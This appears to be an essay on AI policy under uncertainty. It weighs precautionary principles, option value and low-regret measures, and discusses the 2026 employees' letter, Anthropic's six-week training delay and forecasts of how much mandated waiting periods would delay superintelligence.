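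The strong form of the precautionary principle tells people to avoid an activity until somebody has established that it is safe. Sunstein (2003) gives its catchphrase as "better safe than sorry" and objects that every course of action, including inaction, creates some risk. A principle that forbids risky steps therefore forbids every option. Nobody can prove that building superintelligence is safe, or that stopping is, since delay could also cost lives.

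Sachs (2011) replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the strong form is valuable because it shifts the burden of proof and makes firms research their products' risks. This is a good answer to the charge that the principle contradicts itself. A rule requiring an AI company to show that its product is safe doesn't also require the government to show that refusing permission is harmless. But the refusal may still do harm, and somebody has to decide how much proof is enough.

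A narrower version applies only to catastrophes. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, trace it to an influential paper by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who drew on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. Gardiner would minimise the worst loss only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, the other options threaten outcomes they can't accept, and they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The threat must also be realistic, so the bare possibility that dropping a pencil could cause a catastrophe is not a reason to avoid dropping one.

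Gardiner's argument applies only to people who care little about the gains they would give up, and for AI this condition is the hardest to meet. It may hold for someone who expects superintelligence mainly to make comfortable people richer, but not for someone who thinks it could cure ageing. A temporary pause meets the condition more easily than a permanent ban, because it postpones most of the gains instead of giving them up.

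Sunstein attacked the strong form of the precautionary principle but defends a version for catastrophes. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he finds maximin appealing under uncertainty, especially when the worst outcome is extremely bad. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) adds that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and that politicians delay when the burdens are immediate and the benefits are in the distant future. These are reasons to correct for predictable mistakes, but not to ignore probabilities where good estimates exist, as they do for asteroids.

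### When to wait for more evidence

When a government doesn't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, it can pay for the ability to prevent that harm later. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) compares this to buying an option, a contract in which an investor pays a little now for the right to make a trade later.

Information is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the government in the example puts the probability of danger at 10%. Research is then the best of the three choices, with an expected loss of 44.5. A study that could only move the probability to 5% or 15% is worthless for this decision, because research is best at both figures. A study that settled the question would be very valuable. The government would do nothing if the danger was unreal and pause if it was real:

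0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 150 = 15

It should therefore be willing to pay up to 44.5 − 15 = 29.5 for a certain answer.

But the answer might come too late. Let *q* be the chance that a real danger causes the full loss of 1,000 before the study is finished. The expected loss from waiting is then:

0.10 × [150(1 − *q*) + 1,000*q*] = 15 + 85*q*

Waiting is better than choosing research immediately only if *q* is below about 35%. For asteroid 2024 YR4, waiting a few weeks carried little risk, because the possible impact was almost eight years away and telescopes kept collecting new data. For an intelligence explosion, a government that waited for proof might get it only when the machines were already too capable to stop. Monitoring has to start early enough to leave time to act on the results.

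It also matters which steps people can reverse. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. He distinguishes the loss of flexibility from the loss of something unique. Extinction involves both, but most choices about AI concern flexibility. A company that keeps a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) private for six months can still publish them afterwards, but once it publishes them it can't get every copy back. A pause is easy to lift, but a company or country that has fallen behind during it may never catch up.

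### Policies that help whatever the risk is

Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid these calculations where possible. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they recommend policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". One reader replied that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

The main limit of this approach is that showing a policy is better than doing nothing does not show that it is enough. Suppose the research and monitoring in the example would also prevent ordinary cyberattacks that would cause 10 units of loss. The policy's losses would fall to −5 if the danger were imaginary and 390 if it were real, so it would be better than doing nothing at every probability. People who think the danger is imaginary and people who think it is likely could both support it. But if the danger were real, the pause would still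 lose 240 units less than research and monitoring.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, applied a similar test in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026). It looked for measures with low costs or clear benefits even if machines never take over AI research. The measures should also target only serious and irreversible harms, and should not slow the spread of existing AI, put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator likely to be misused. The full report (IFP) recommends at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, legal protection for whistleblowers, and better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

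Some other recommendations are harder to call low-regret. The institute wants tighter controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, so that the United States has more time to manage the risks. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of a two-country race in which the country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that model is right, the controls might do little to end the race.

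The institute also suggests agreeing in advance on what would trigger a slowdown. Governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research were dangerous and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computers to safety work or to useful applications of existing AI. Sceptics could accept such a rule because they expect nobody to reach the thresholds. The hard part is choosing a threshold that a company will cross early enough for the slowdown to help.

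It is uncertain how serious the danger is, and also whether governments can design good rules. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, called the uncertainty itself the most salient fact for policymakers, but opposed safety standards at the time because its author doubted that officials could write good ones. That doubt is a reason to build expertise before writing detailed rules, provided there is time to do both.

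### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By the next day, the letter had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

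The employees wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. This is close to Sunstein's idea of buying an option, and it suits people who disagree about the probability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the request should be uncontroversial, because companies and governments that don't prepare early may find it too late to cooperate.

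Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the employees turned to the government. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but when both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and may do little to make the world safer.

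An agreement would solve this only if the companies and countries could check that the others were keeping to it. According to The New Indian Express, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests left out underground explosions, which other countries could not detect from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Tools for telling them apart would therefore be useful even to a government that hasn't decided whether it wants a slowdown.

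### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the safety work wasn't good enough by January. He called a six-week delay "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

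The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated that the six-week delay to the training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay.

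Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. He wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland modelled the effect on two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to study superintelligence.

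| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. On their figures, a 60-day wait would gain about four months. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The exact numbers deserve little trust because the forecasting model relies on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI would speed up its own development. The explanation for the short delays is more secure, because it depends mainly on companies having a good older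 AI model to work with.

Days of delay are also an incomplete measure of safety. If Anthropic used the six weeks to protect a dangerous model from theft, the benefit could be large even if the next model arrived almost on time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

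Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that Anthropic itself decides when the work is good enough. In its October share prospectus, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. In September, after earlier temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

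### Too much power or too little effect?

Some critics think Amodei's proposals would mainly protect companies like his. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that large laboratories with many lawyers would write the rules and then shut out newcomers. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam also objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could stop it. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire the regulations that govern them.

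Parts of Amodei's plan don't fit this charge well. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants companies that obey the new rules to remain liable for harm they cause. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. But the essay isn't binding, and a law could be worded quite differently. Companies would also have reason to try to capture an agency that could extend a waiting period at its own discretion, whatever its founders intended. Clear limits on that discretion and published reasons for each decision would reduce the danger without requiring anyone to guess at Amodei's motives.

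Other critics think the steps are far too weak. Mowshowitz supports many of them but doubts that the tests and risk reports would be hard for companies to game. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. Under his plan, if China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. In July, the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

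Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. People therefore disagree about what a pause would achieve as well as how likely a catastrophe is. In the invented example, if only one country paused while a rival carried on, the loss from pausing when the danger was real might rise from 150 to 600. Research would then be better than the pause whether or not the danger was real, and none of the four rules would favour pausing. If every country joined, the loss might stay at about 150, and the pause would again be the best choice when the danger was very likely to be real.

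Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone took part. If he says yes, the main obstacle is getting other countries to join and checking that they comply. If he says no, he must object either because people would lose benefits by waiting or because he believes companies can build AI safely without a pause.
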